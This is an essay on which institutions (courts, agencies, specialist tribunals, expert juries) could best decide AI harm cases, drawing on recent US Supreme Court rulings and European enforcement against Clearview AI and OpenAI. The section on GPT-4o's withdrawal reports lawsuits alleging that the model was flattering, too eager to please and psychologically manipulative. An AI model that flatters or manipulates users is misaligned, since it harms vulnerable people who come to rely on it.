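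Experience helped trial judges less than supporters of specialist courts might expect. In *Practice Makes Perfect?*, David Schwartz found no evidence that judges with more experience of claim construction appeals did better in later ones. Reversal rates are a crude test, though, because parties choose which cases to appeal. The figures also depend on how a study is designed, as *Empirical Analyses of Judicial Opinions* (2016) discusses. If an appeals court rejects one of a judge's four readings in a case, for instance, a researcher could count one mistake in four readings or one bad decision in one case.

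Many Federal Circuit judges are experts in patent law but have no scientific training. The Patent Office's specialist judges, who sit on the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, are more like the panel in the third version of Dolan's case. Since 2012 they have heard challenges to patents in panels of three. Most of these judges have a degree in science or engineering as well as one in law. Once the office accepts a challenge, the board normally has a year to decide it.

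The board can reach a very different result from a jury. In 2021 a Texas jury ordered the chipmaker Intel to pay VLSI Technology $2.18 billion for infringing two patents. In 2023 the board found the challenged parts of both patents invalid. The board's expertise alone does not explain the difference, because a challenger needs stronger proof in court than before the board. Patent owners have complained that the board is too hostile to them, and in 2013 Randall Rader, then the Federal Circuit's chief judge, compared its panels to death squads.

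Dreyfuss worries more about a narrow outlook. Judges who hear only one subject miss ideas from the rest of the law, and no other court is working on the same questions to offer them a better answer. They may also stretch the law to serve the aims of their own field. The Supreme Court corrected one example in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006). The Federal Circuit had been granting almost every successful patent owner an injunction, and the justices told it to apply the same test as in other cases. An AI tribunal might similarly invent its own version of reasonable care and hold a chatbot to a different standard from a pharmacist who gives the same bad advice.

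### The Commerce Court

Congress once abolished a specialist court because too few people trusted it. President William Howard Taft wanted expert judges to hear challenges to orders of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads, and in 1910 Congress created the five-judge Commerce Court to hear them. Opponents had warned from the start that railroads would capture the court, and shippers soon believed they had.

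The Commerce Court quickly interpreted railroad law in ways that expanded its own powers. Dreyfuss notes that the Supreme Court affirmed only one of the first five decisions it reviewed. In July 1912 the House of Representatives impeached one of the Commerce Court's judges, Robert Archbald, by 223 votes to 1, according to Railway Age. The charges included pressing railroads for favours while he was a judge. The Senate removed him in January 1913. The Federal Judicial Center's *Commerce Court, 1910-1913* records that Taft vetoed a first attempt to abolish the court, but it closed at the end of 1913 with the support of his successor, Woodrow Wilson.

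None of this proves that railroads controlled the court. Archbald was one of five judges, and the reversals may only mean that the Supreme Court wanted judges to leave more to the commission. But Dreyfuss argues that a specialist court needs the confidence of the people who use it, however good its decisions are. Interest groups also have more reason to fight over five seats on a court that hears only their cases than over hundreds of general judgeships. Large AI developers and their critics would have the same reason to fight over an AI tribunal's seats.

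### What agencies know about AI

The case for agencies assumes that their staff study an industry all year round. But with advanced AI, the companies hold most of the knowledge. They have the training data, internal test results and unreleased models, and they can pay far more than a government. The main US federal pay scale has a maximum just under $200,000 a year. Scherer, who wanted an AI agency, had doubts about how much expertise such an agency could attract.

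The EU's AI Office had about 40 people working on AI safety, slightly more than the number of companies the Commission questioned in August 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, by its own count, and has tested advanced models before their release. But it is not a regulator and relies on developers' cooperation.

The US government as a whole has been losing experts. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes presidential orders for large-scale layoffs and new rules that make some career officials easier to dismiss. Over the same two years, federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI. The losses suggest that a new AI agency would find fewer experienced officials to borrow from elsewhere, but the evidence covers the whole government and does not show that the few offices dealing with AI safety have shrunk.

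More staff would solve only part of the problem. The FDA had plenty of scientists in 1991, but it had not seen Dow Corning's documents. An AI agency would need legal power to inspect models and records, as the European Commission now has, and enough staff to understand what it found.

### Expertise that outsiders cannot check

Caputo argues that an agency that did manage to hire those people would face a different problem, which he calls the "capability-accountability trap". An agency has to become more sophisticated to govern a complicated technology, and that makes its decisions harder for courts, legislators and the public to understand. If they cannot understand a decision, they cannot tell whether it serves the public.

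Caputo traces the problem to the railroads. Judges could not work out for themselves whether a freight rate was reasonable, so by about 1913 they were mostly checking whether the Interstate Commerce Commission had held a proper hearing and had evidence for its conclusion. Courts later did much the same with other agencies. Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency," during a 1984 case about air pollution.

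A judge reviewing a decision about chatbots would be in a similar position. Suppose an agency runs 40,000 test conversations and orders a developer to stop its chatbot answering questions about blood thinners. The judge can check whether the agency gave reasons and answered the developer's objections. The judge would find it much harder to tell whether the test conversations resembled those of real patients, and the decision may depend on that.

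These checks also accumulate. Caputo's example is a recent change to the American limit on fine particles in the air. Changing that one number took three years, and the agency had to deal with 700,000 comments and write a 200-page introduction. Some of that effort probably had little to do with scientific understanding, since industries would fight an expensive rule even if every judge understood the science. In Caputo's view, the Supreme Court's recent rulings against agencies are an attempt to make government easier to understand, but they do so by making it less capable.

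Caputo would rather use AI to help outsiders follow what an agency has done. A model could put technical material into plain language and identify the assumptions behind a conclusion. Agencies would keep a file on every AI system they used, and courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly. This might well help a judge with a 10,000-page record. In a case about AI itself, though, it would be awkward if the judge had to rely on the developer's model, or a competitor's, to understand the evidence against the developer.

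Like an agency, a judge who appoints a panel of scientists cannot easily check their work. This is one reason to let both sides question the scientists in public.

### Expert juries and neutral advisers

If ordinary jurors cannot follow the evidence about AI, a court could look for jurors with the right expertise. In The Regulatory Review's *Use Specialized Juries in AI Litigation*, the law professor Kevin Frazier proposes juries of experts and professional peers for the most complex AI cases. Specialist juries were used as early as 1394, when cooks and fishmongers tried a man accused of selling bad food. Delaware has allowed special juries in complex civil cases since 1987, if one of the parties asks.

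The main legal obstacle in federal courts is the Seventh Amendment, which protects the right to a jury in many civil cases. Frazier relies on a 1980 ruling by the appeals court in Philadelphia that courts may deny a jury trial when a case is too complex for a jury to decide rationally. Few courts have followed that ruling, and the appeals court that covers California rejected such an exception in 1979. The amendment does not bind state courts, where most of the families are suing OpenAI, but states have their own jury rights.

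A jury of AI engineers could judge the developer's testing in Dolan's case but, like any other jury, would need a doctor to explain the bleeding. In San Francisco, many of the people qualified to sit would work for a developer, own shares in one or hope to be hired by one. Deciding what care is reasonable also takes more than technical knowledge. Engineers may accept a rate of mistakes that patients would not, and an ordinary jury gives patients' views some weight.

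Neutral advisers are the more promising idea because they can supply the missing knowledge and leave the decision to the judge or jury. One defence lawyer told Hooper and colleagues that the parties' own experts became more candid in front of respected scientists in their field. Later independent reviews also reached the same conclusions as both panels of advisers.

But good advisers are hard to find. Pointer's selection committee spent about half its time checking candidates for conflicts of interest, yet one panel member later asked a defendant to help pay for a medical conference. The Los Angeles Times' *Breast Implant Panel Accused of Conflict* reported that lawyers for the women tried to have the panel's report withdrawn. Pointer refused. Neutral AI experts may be even harder to find, since many academic researchers depend on developers for funding, computing power or access to models.

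Hooper and colleagues recommend such panels only for exceptional cases, with a written list of questions, a budget and clear rules on conflicts of interest. In AI cases, panels best suit technical questions that many lawsuits share, such as what testing of medical answers was practical in a given year. A panel would be poor value for one dispute over C$650. Most of Pointer's experts thought firmer deadlines would have let them finish in one year instead of three. Dominguez Braswell's standing body for technical questions could save more time, because its members would already have been checked for conflicts when a judge needed them.

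## Whose decision is final

A body that only answers a judge's technical questions leaves the decision to the judge. An agency or tribunal can decide cases itself, but the losing side will often go to court. Suppose a panel of engineers and doctors takes four months to find that Ruth Dolan's developer should have tested common pairs of drugs. If a court then spends three years rehearing the same evidence, the panel will only have added four months to the case.

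Courts differ in how far they will reopen decisions by agencies and tribunals, and the US Supreme Court changed many of the limits in five decisions between June 2024 and June 2026. None was about AI, but Congress would have to design any AI agency or tribunal to fit them.

### Fines and juries

George Jarkesy had raised about $24 million from 120 investors for two funds. In 2013 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused him and his firm of misleading them, partly by inflating the funds' value. The SEC could have sued in a federal court, with a jury, but it chose to bring the case before one of its own judges. That judge gave a first decision in 2014, and the commissioners took until 2020 to issue the final order, which included a $300,000 penalty. The case ended in the Supreme Court, where six of the nine justices held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that he had been entitled to a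 jury.

The majority first asked whether the case resembled those that juries have traditionally decided. The remedy mattered most, because only courts of law, which used juries, could traditionally order a payment meant to punish someone. The SEC's claim was also much like an ordinary fraud claim. The majority then found that securities fraud did not fall under the exception for "public rights", a group of subjects, such as taxes, immigration and public benefits, that Congress can leave to officials.

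An AI agency that fined a developer for lying about its safety tests would be bringing much the same kind of case. A fine for a careless answer about ibuprofen would resemble a negligence claim, which juries also traditionally decide. The agency would have a better argument for avoiding a jury if it fined a developer for failing to file a test report. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), the Supreme Court allowed the workplace safety commission that Dominguez Braswell used as a model to decide penalties without a jury, because Congress had created duties unknown to the common law. The Court read that decision narrowly in *Jarkesy* but did not overrule it.

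Lower courts disagree about how broadly *Jarkesy* applies. Gilbert Orbea notes in *Finding Jarkesy's Limit* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026) that one court relied on *Jarkesy* to cancel an FTC order that told a tax company to stop deceptive advertising but imposed no fine. If other judges agreed, an agency might have to go to court even to make a developer change its chatbot's answers about medicines. Orbea, who works for a group that filed a brief supporting agency fines, thinks such rulings go too far. The Supreme Court has agreed to hear *Department of Labor v. Sun Valley Orchards*, which may clarify the public-rights exception.

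### Who interprets the statute

The day after *Jarkesy*, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Since *Chevron* was decided in 1984, judges had accepted any reasonable agency reading of an ambiguous statute. The Court told them to find the best reading themselves. The case arose because a federal agency had required fishing companies to pay for the observers who monitored their catch, at an estimated cost of up to $710 a day. The statute allowed the agency to require observers but did not say who had to pay for them on herring boats.

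Agencies kept some of their influence. A judge may still find an agency's reading persuasive, and courts still largely defer to its findings of fact. Congress can also explicitly leave a decision to the agency, for example by telling it to require "appropriate" testing. But if Congress gave an agency authority over "AI products" without defining them, a judge could now reject the agency's view on whether a chatbot is a product under that statute. Under *Chevron*, the agency could probably have settled that question itself.

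A year later, the Supreme Court let trial judges reopen an agency's interpretation long after the agency had announced it. According to Reed Smith's *Supreme Court gives courts wide latitude to disregard FCC guidance*, the healthcare company McKesson sent unwanted advertising by fax in 2009 and 2010, and a chiropractic clinic sued in 2014. The judge let the clinic sue on behalf of other recipients. In 2019 the FCC ruled that the ban on such faxes did not cover those received through an online service. Manatt's *McLaughlin v. McKesson* explains that the judge treated this ruling as binding and ended the class action because nobody could tell which recipients had received the faxes on paper. That left the clinic with a $6,000 claim over 12 faxes, according to Troutman Pepper Locke.

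The clinic won in June 2025. According to SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation* (2025), the ruling requires trial judges to interpret a statute independently while giving the agency's view "appropriate respect". That August, in *True Health Chiropractic, Inc. v. McKesson Corp* (2025), the Ninth Circuit sent the dispute back to the trial court, more than 15 years after the first faxes.

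The justices split six to three on a hard question. A federal statute gives people 60 days to challenge certain agency orders in an appeals court. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that people who don't do so should not be able to attack the order later, since everyone else has been relying on it. But the clinic could hardly be expected to challenge every FCC order that might one day affect it.

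The Supreme Court's decision makes a quick declaratory ruling on AI less valuable. If an agency declared that chatbots are products, developers might redesign them, and five years later a judge in Texas could reject the agency's reading while a judge in California accepted it. The FCC's ruling on AI-generated voices could be challenged in the same way. NCLC's *Supreme Court TCPA Ruling Restricts FCC's Powers* predicts that the uncertainty will hurt callers as well as consumers, because callers had also used FCC rulings to defend themselves. Congress could prevent late challenges to an AI agency's rules by forbidding them in the statute, as it has in some environmental laws.

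### Fines that do not bind

Some agencies, such as the FCC, can announce a fine but need a court to collect it. AT&T and Verizon challenged their FCC fines in the Supreme Court case *Federal Communications Commission v. AT&T, Inc* (2026). The companies had sold their customers' locations, through intermediaries, to businesses such as roadside assistance services. In 2018, news reports revealed that a Missouri sheriff had obtained location data by uploading irrelevant documents instead of legal authorisation. The FCC proposed fines in 2020 and issued final orders in 2024, fining AT&T about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million. Both companies paid and then asked appeals courts to cancel the orders.

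On 4 June 2026 the justices ruled for the FCC by eight votes to one, because a company can refuse to pay a fine. The FCC cannot seize the company's assets, charge interest or hold the unpaid fine against it in other proceedings. To collect, the Justice Department has to sue within five years and prove the case to a jury from the beginning. For that trial, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote, "it is as if the Commission never found any facts at all". The judge would not have to accept the FCC's view of the law either. The SEC, by contrast, could have taken its penalty out of Jarkesy's wages without a jury hearing the case.

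Justice Clarence Thomas dissented because the FCC's orders had required the companies to pay within 30 days. He wrote that the agency said the orders were not really binding only after the companies had paid more than $100 million. He would have given them another chance to choose a jury. The majority did not decide whether the companies could get a refund.

The FCC can keep its procedure, but a company that refuses to pay can make it very slow. If AT&T had refused, the Justice Department could have waited until 2029 to sue, 11 years after the news reports, or never sued. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) points out that Congress could reduce an agency's dependence on the department by letting the agency bring its own lawsuits. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Forfeiture Regime, Clarifying Limits of Jarkesy* (2026), advises companies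 to treat the agency's proceedings as the first phase of litigation, but still thinks the FCC has considerable leverage, since many companies would rather settle than go through both phases.

### Who can dismiss the decision-makers

The president may also be able to influence a decision by dismissing the people who make it. The FTC's statute gave commissioners seven-year terms and allowed the president to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The majority overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners from dismissal.

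The Constitution gives executive power to the president, and the majority reasoned that the president must therefore be able to remove the officials who exercise it. The majority counted writing binding rules, suing companies and deciding cases inside an agency as executive power. Mayer Brown expects the ruling to apply to the Consumer Product Safety Commission as well (*Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections*, 2026). Even if Congress gave the members of an AI commission seven-year terms, a new president could dismiss them all in the first week.

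The majority did not say whether this applies to bodies that only decide disputes. They left "for another day" the question of judges on the Tax Court and the Court of Federal Claims, who have fixed terms instead of the life tenure of ordinary federal judges. This matters for the vaccine programme because its special masters belong to the Court of Federal Claims. In 1958 the Supreme Court had protected a member of the War Claims Commission, which only decided compensation claims, but that decision relied heavily on *Humphrey's Executor*.

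The dissenters asked why any of these courts would be exempt under the majority's reasoning, now that deciding cases inside an agency counts as executive power. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says the ruling may also affect the administrative law judges who hear cases within agencies. An AI tribunal would probably have the best chance of keeping its members' protection against removal without cause if Congress set it up as a separate court with no power to investigate or write rules.

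Congress could also require several members, or more than a bare majority, to agree before a commission acts. That would make it harder for a president to control the commission through one party's members. But deadlock or empty seats could then stop the commission's work.

### Testing an invented tribunal

Suppose Congress creates a federal AI tribunal whose three members are a lawyer, a pharmacologist and a software engineer. They serve for seven years, and the president can dismiss them only for misconduct. The tribunal's own staff investigate developers and bring the cases. After four months, it finds that Dolan's developer did not take reasonable care in testing an "AI product" and fines it $20 million. It can take the money from the developer's bank account immediately, and an appeals court must accept its findings of fact if enough evidence supports them.

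The fine would almost certainly fail under *Jarkesy*, because it punishes something close to negligence and the developer never gets a jury. The tribunal's members would probably lose their protection from dismissal, since they also investigate and prosecute. The tribunal itself could still survive, because the Supreme Court has usually struck out only the clause that protects the members. Even if the fine were upheld, a court would decide for itself whether a chatbot is an "AI product".

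| Weakness | Possible change | Cost of the change |
|---|---|---|
| The developer must pay before any jury trial | Make the fine unenforceable until the government wins a new trial, with no interest or other penalty for waiting | A second case, perhaps years later |
| Only the tribunal can hear the case | Let the developer choose a federal court at the start | Developers that expect to do better before a jury will leave |
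| The duty resembles negligence | Fine only breaches of new, specific duties, such as filing test results | Carelessness goes unpunished, and a court may still require a jury |
| "AI product" has no definition | Define it in the statute, or tell an agency to define it | Congress has to agree on the wording or give up control of it |
| The tribunal investigates, prosecutes and judges | Leave it only the judging, as a separate court | Another body must bring the cases, and the members may still lose their protection |

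Making the fine non-binding is the safest change, because the Supreme Court has approved it for the FCC. The Congressional Research Service thinks the same decision gives some support to letting the developer choose the venue, but no ruling has settled that. The tribunal could also order the developer to fix its chatbot instead of imposing a fine. Juries have not traditionally decided whether to grant such orders, which is also why a judge can block a model without a jury. However, some courts may extend *Jarkesy* to agency orders.

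A non-binding fine is worth less than its face value. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the government sues to collect the $20 million and a 70 per cent chance that it then wins, and that a trial costs the developer $3 million. If the developer waits, it can expect to pay

0.6 × (0.7 × $20 million + $3 million) = $10.2 million.

It therefore has little financial reason to settle for more than about half the fine, even if the panel's findings were excellent.

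Dolan's own claim would be harder to keep from a jury, because a claim for damages by one private party against another is the usual example of a private right. The vaccine programme avoids this problem because claimants seek payment from a government fund. A state could create the tribunal instead, since the Seventh Amendment does not bind the states. Most states already send workplace injury claims to boards without juries. But states have their own jury rights, and their tribunals might disagree with one another.

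An older federal model would let Dolan use the panel's findings in court. In the early twentieth century, the Interstate Commerce Commission could order a railroad to compensate customers it had overcharged. If the railroad refused, the customer had to sue, but the jury could rely on the commission's report unless the railroad produced evidence against it. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in *Meeker v. Lehigh Valley Railroad* (1915) and relied on that case when it approved the FCC's fines. A federal AI tribunal could make Dolan a non-binding award on the same terms. The developer could still have its trial, but it would have to explain to the jury why the pharmacologist and the engineer were wrong.

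### Clearview AI in the British tribunals

European regulators' decisions can also take years to become final, even though the regulators do not have to work around juries. Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet so that its customers could identify people. In May 2022 Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner, fined it about £7.5 million and ordered it to stop collecting UK residents' data and to delete what it had.

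Clearview appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, which can reconsider the facts as well as the law in such cases. In October 2023 the tribunal ruled for the company. It accepted that Clearview's service was connected with monitoring people's behaviour in Britain, but held that the work fell outside British data protection law because the company's customers were all foreign police and security bodies or their contractors.

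The Information Commissioner appealed on points of law, and in October 2025 the Upper Tribunal reversed the decision. It held that the exclusion for foreign governments' activities does not cover a private company that sells services to them. It sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to consider the rest of Clearview's appeal. Three years and five months after the fine, neither tribunal had decided whether the company had broken the law. The Commissioner cannot collect a fine while an appeal is pending.

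The appeals produced a binding rule, so another company with only foreign government customers will find it harder to escape British law. The First-tier Tribunal, a specialist body, was wrong about the law's reach, and a higher tribunal corrected the mistake. The First-tier Tribunal could have saved time by also deciding whether Clearview had broken the law, in case its ruling on reach was overturned, but that extra work would have been wasted if the ruling had stood.

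### Italy and ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, before any court had considered the matter, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no adequate legal basis for using personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. A security fault had also exposed some users' data that month. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding an age check, clearer privacy information and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training.

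The investigation continued, and in December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine and ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times the company's revenue in Italy during the relevant period. It appealed to the Court of Rome, an ordinary court, which suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it in March 2026, almost three years after the first order.

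The emergency order changed ChatGPT in four weeks, while the fine came 20 months later and did not last. A regulator that can stop a product may get most of what it wants before a judge rules. Quick access to a court is therefore more important, because a company that loses a month of business to a mistaken order may never recover the money. The European Commission's fines under the AI Act will also take effect before any court has reviewed them, and an appeal does not automatically suspend them. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase these fines.

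### Protection and delay

The best argument for strong judicial review is that some agencies act as both prosecutor and judge. Officials who approved an investigation have a reason to conclude that they were right to start it. In the LabMD case, the FTC's commissioners overruled their own judge to uphold a complaint they had authorised. A court with no stake in the investigation can catch bias as well as honest mistakes. Such review matters more when an order can cut off a whole country's access to a chatbot.

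Little of the delay in these cases came from judges rejecting an expert's technical findings. The justices in *Jarkesy* and *AT&T* decided who was entitled to a jury. The fax case depended on the meaning of a statute, and the Clearview appeals on how far British law reaches. Engineers could not have settled any of these questions. An AI statute could let either side take a legal question like these to an appeals court at the start, while the tribunal continued to hear the technical evidence. That would shorten many disputes, but it would not help when the developer is entitled to have a jury hear the technical evidence again.

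## What happens to a rule when the technology changes

By the time a court or agency has settled a question about one chatbot, the developer may be offering a different product. Bernard and Hendrix report that OpenAI began adding a system of autonomous agents called Dots to ChatGPT at the start of October 2026. A rule that chatbots must ask about other medicines before answering a question about doses would have helped Ruth Dolan, but it would not help a patient whose agent puts ibuprofen in an online shopping basket without anybody asking about doses. Until someone extended the rule, it would miss cases its drafters would have wanted to cover.

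### How long a rule has to last

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argued that a rule costs more to create than a standard, because someone has to work out its content before anybody acts. A standard such as "reasonable care" costs more to use, because people need advice on what it requires and a judge or jury has to work that out again if there is a dispute. Kaplow also expected people to follow a rule more closely than a standard if they can find out cheaply what the rule requires.

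These costs give a simple test. Suppose that dealing with one case under a rule saves an amount *s* compared with dealing with it under a standard. If there are *N* cases a year and the rule stays useful for *T* years, the total saving is *N* × *T* × *s*. The rule is worth making if that exceeds the cost of making it, *P*:

*N* × *T* × *s* > *P*.

If a rule costs $5 million to make and saves $10,000 a case, it saves more than it cost only if it applies to more than 500 cases before changes in the technology make it obsolete. The break-even point is 50 cases a year if the rule lasts ten years and 250 a year if it lasts two. A hospital that pays a lawyer to advise whether it may use a chatbot counts as a case, even if there is no lawsuit.

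The time an agency spends writing a rule can also shorten the period in which the rule is useful. Suppose a rule would suit chatbots for three years from the first draft. If the agency finished it at once, the rule would need to cover about 167 cases a year to break even. If the agency took 20 months, as California's did with driverless cars, the rule would be useful for only 16 months and would need to cover 375 cases a year.

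If an agency can amend a rule cheaply instead of replacing it, it needs far fewer cases to justify the cost. An agency that wrote a new $5 million rule every two years would spend $25 million in a decade and need 250 cases a year. If it instead amended the first rule four times at $1 million each, it would spend $9 million and need only 90 cases a year.

The test leaves out the harm people suffer while the law is unclear. A developer that does not know how much testing counts as reasonable may do too little. If a clear rule would prevent $1 million of harm a year, the two-year rule needs only 150 cases a year to pay for itself, and the ten-year rule needs none. The test also leaves out the harm an outdated rule can do, since the rule stays in force until somebody changes it. A rule that makes a chatbot ask about medicines it can already see in a patient's records would waste a little time.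 An outdated safety test could be worse, because a dangerous model might pass it.

Courts can also make rules in Kaplow's sense. Once an appeal court has decided what reasonable care requires in a common situation, later courts have a rule to follow. The parties to that appeal have paid most of the cost of making that rule.

### Whether to wait

If a rule may soon be out of date, lawmakers could wait until they know more. In *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking*, Parisi, Fon and Ghei (2001) treat a new law as an investment because lawmakers are unsure how much good it will do, cannot get back what they spent on it if it fails, and can usually choose to act later.

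For example, suppose a state could spend $5 million on a rule about how chatbots store medical histories. There is an even chance that developers will keep storing them that way, which would make the rule worth $20 million, or that they will stop, which would make it worthless. Acting now is worth

0.5 × $20 million − $5 million = $5 million.

If the state waits a year to find out, it spends the money only if the rule turns out to be useful, but it loses the first year's benefit. If that benefit is $2 million, waiting is worth

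0.5 × ($20 million − $2 million − $5 million) = $6.5 million.

Waiting is better here if the first year's benefit is less than $5 million. Waiting is less attractive if lawmakers would learn more by trying the rule than by watching the market, a possibility Parisi and colleagues include in an extension of their model.

Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, applies this reasoning to American AI bills. Regulators who wait can still act once they see where the problems are. Meanwhile, they can use existing tools such as product recalls and consumer protection law. Rinehart counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that already bear on AI. He accepts that legal uncertainty during the delay hurts companies using AI, but thinks hasty state laws could leave them worse off.

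The argument depends on lawmakers acting once they have learned enough. Gould and Van Loo (2025) give reasons to doubt this in their study of how Congress deals with the risk of financial crises. Members think about the next election, while a law against future harm imposes costs now. The industries that would bear those costs organise against it and can point to uncertainty about the harm. AI legislation faces similar obstacles. Being able to legislate later is worth little if Congress is unlikely to do so, and courts will keep deciding cases in the meantime, even if no one has learned enough.

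Waiting is also a poor choice when the possible harm is very large. Fagan and Khan, in *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules*, model lawmakers who save money by delaying a preventive law but risk a crisis arriving first. Suppose a rogue agent has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, an expected loss of $100 million a year. A rule that cost $5 million to write and removed a tenth of that risk would prevent $10 million of expected loss each year. A full calculation would also subtract developers' compliance costs, which could be far more than $5 million.

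The case for acting early is stronger when nobody can undo the harm. A legislature can repeal a pointless testing requirement, although it may not be able to bring back a small developer that closed because of it. It cannot recall a dangerous model once other people have copied it. The value of waiting is therefore a much better argument for delay on many ordinary questions about chatbots than on the power to block a model.

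### How courts change their minds

A court can revise a precedent only when someone brings a suitable case. The US Supreme Court held in 1967, and again in 1992, that a state could not make a mail-order company collect its sales tax unless the company had staff or premises there. As online shopping grew, this gave remote sellers a large advantage over local shops. South Dakota passed a law that openly contradicted the precedent, partly to give the justices a reason to reconsider it. They overruled the precedent in 2018 by five votes to four. The dissenters agreed that the original decision had been wrong, but wanted to leave the change to Congress.

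Judges more often move in small steps by distinguishing earlier cases. Fernandez and Ponzetto (2010), in *Stare Decisis*, explain this by the duty to write an opinion. A judge has to present a decision as consistent with precedent, and that takes more effort the further the judge departs from it. In the simplest version of their model, the new rule is a weighted average of the old one and the one the judge would prefer:

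new rule = (preferred rule + *c* × old rule) / (1 + *c*),

where *c* measures how hard it is to justify a change. If *c* is 3, each judge moves the law a quarter of the way.

Suppose the courts have settled that a careful developer tests the 1,000 most common pairs of drugs. Better software then makes it cheap to test 9,000, and every judge would now choose that number. The first judge to hear an appeal raises the requirement to 3,000, the second to 4,500, and the fifth to about 7,100. With one appeal every two years, reaching 7,100 takes ten years, even though every judge agrees on the goal.

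Courts change the law slowly. This helps when judges have different biases, because no single judge can push the law very far, but it does harm when the facts have changed and everyone can see what the law should now be. In related work on changing social conditions, Fernandez and Ponzetto found that legislation suits sudden shocks, while judges are better at steady adjustment. Chatbots that get slightly better every few months call for steady adjustment, but the arrival of agents that can spend a patient's money looks more like a shock.

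Courts avoid much of the problem if they never set a number. If a jury had to decide only whether Dolan's developer took reasonable care, it could expect 9,000 tests as soon as competent developers were running them. But the developer would have had less warning of what the law required. A court's new ruling normally also applies to past conduct, so a company may have to pay damages for something that earlier decisions seemed to allow.

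### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

A product can also disappear before a court rules on it. OpenAI released its GPT-4o model in May 2024 and removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025. It soon restored the model for paying subscribers because users objected, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Some users had become attached to the model's flattering manner.

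That November, lawyers filed seven suits in California on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The suits allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was too eager to please and psychologically manipulative. On 13 February 2026 the company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day and that newer models offered much of what people had liked about it. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1, one of those newer models, from ChatGPT on 11 March (*Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

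The plaintiffs can still seek compensation, because a jury would judge GPT-4o as it was when the harm happened. But an order to redesign it would now protect few people. Hardly any ChatGPT users were still choosing the model when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT, though OpenAI kept it available to other companies' software. To protect current users, an order would have to cover later models with the same fault. An order that broad might be too vague to enforce, as the FTC's order against LabMD was.

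The newer models may matter as evidence. American courts usually stop a plaintiff from using a later improvement to prove that the defendant was careless, because companies might otherwise be afraid to make their products safer. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California's Supreme Court held that the state's version of this rule does not apply to strict liability. The plaintiffs may therefore be able to show a jury how OpenAI's later models handle similar conversations if a chatbot is a product, but this will be harder if it is a service.

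### How agencies and tribunals revise

An agency can start work on an amendment as soon as it notices that chatbots have turned into AI agents, without waiting for a lawsuit. But an American agency normally has to repeat the whole rulemaking procedure to amend a regulation, and it must explain the change.

The burden of justifying each new rule can keep old rules in place for decades. In 1971 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration adopted limits for several hundred chemicals in workplace air, mostly from existing lists. In 1989 it tried to catch up by setting limits for 428 substances in a single regulation. An appeals court struck the regulation down in 1992 because the agency had not justified each limit separately. The 1971 limits came back into force, and most of them still apply. An AI agency that wrote one rule for medical advice, another for legal advice and so on could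 also end up with more rules than its staff could update.

Agencies can act more quickly by granting exemptions, issuing a new declaratory ruling or announcing that they will not enforce an outdated requirement. Companies can rely less on these measures, because a later administration can withdraw them just as quickly and a court may reject the agency's new reading of its statute.

Panels of a specialist tribunal can usually change their approach from one case to the next, but they cannot change the statute that created them. ICANN's three-part test for disputes over web addresses has not changed since 1999, but the published guide to how panels apply it has gone through several editions. The health secretary can amend the vaccine injury table, but special masters cannot hear claims about a new kind of vaccine until Congress taxes it. If a statute gave a tribunal power over "chatbots", its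 members might have to turn away a patient harmed by an AI agent, even if they understood what had gone wrong.

| Venue | What starts a revision | Main obstacle | Does the change apply to past conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary court | An appeal in a new case | Justifying a departure from precedent | Normally |
| Agency, by regulation | The agency's own decision, or an order from the legislature or a court | A new draft, public comments and written reasons | Normally not |
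| Specialist tribunal | A new claim | The limits of its statute, which only the legislature can change | Normally |

### The EU's postponement

Legislatures can revise a statute quickly. The EU's AI Act sets special duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The first of these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until technical standards were available, according to FoxxeLabs' *Digital Omnibus Could Push EU AI Act High-Risk Compliance to December 2027*. The final law instead sets fixed start dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside other products, according to Leaseurope, a trade association.

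The amendment took about eight months. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, and the law firm Garrigues said it was published at the last minute.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national systems for supervising and checking AI, not to new technology. The original Act set a starting date before anyone had written the details that would show companies how to comply.

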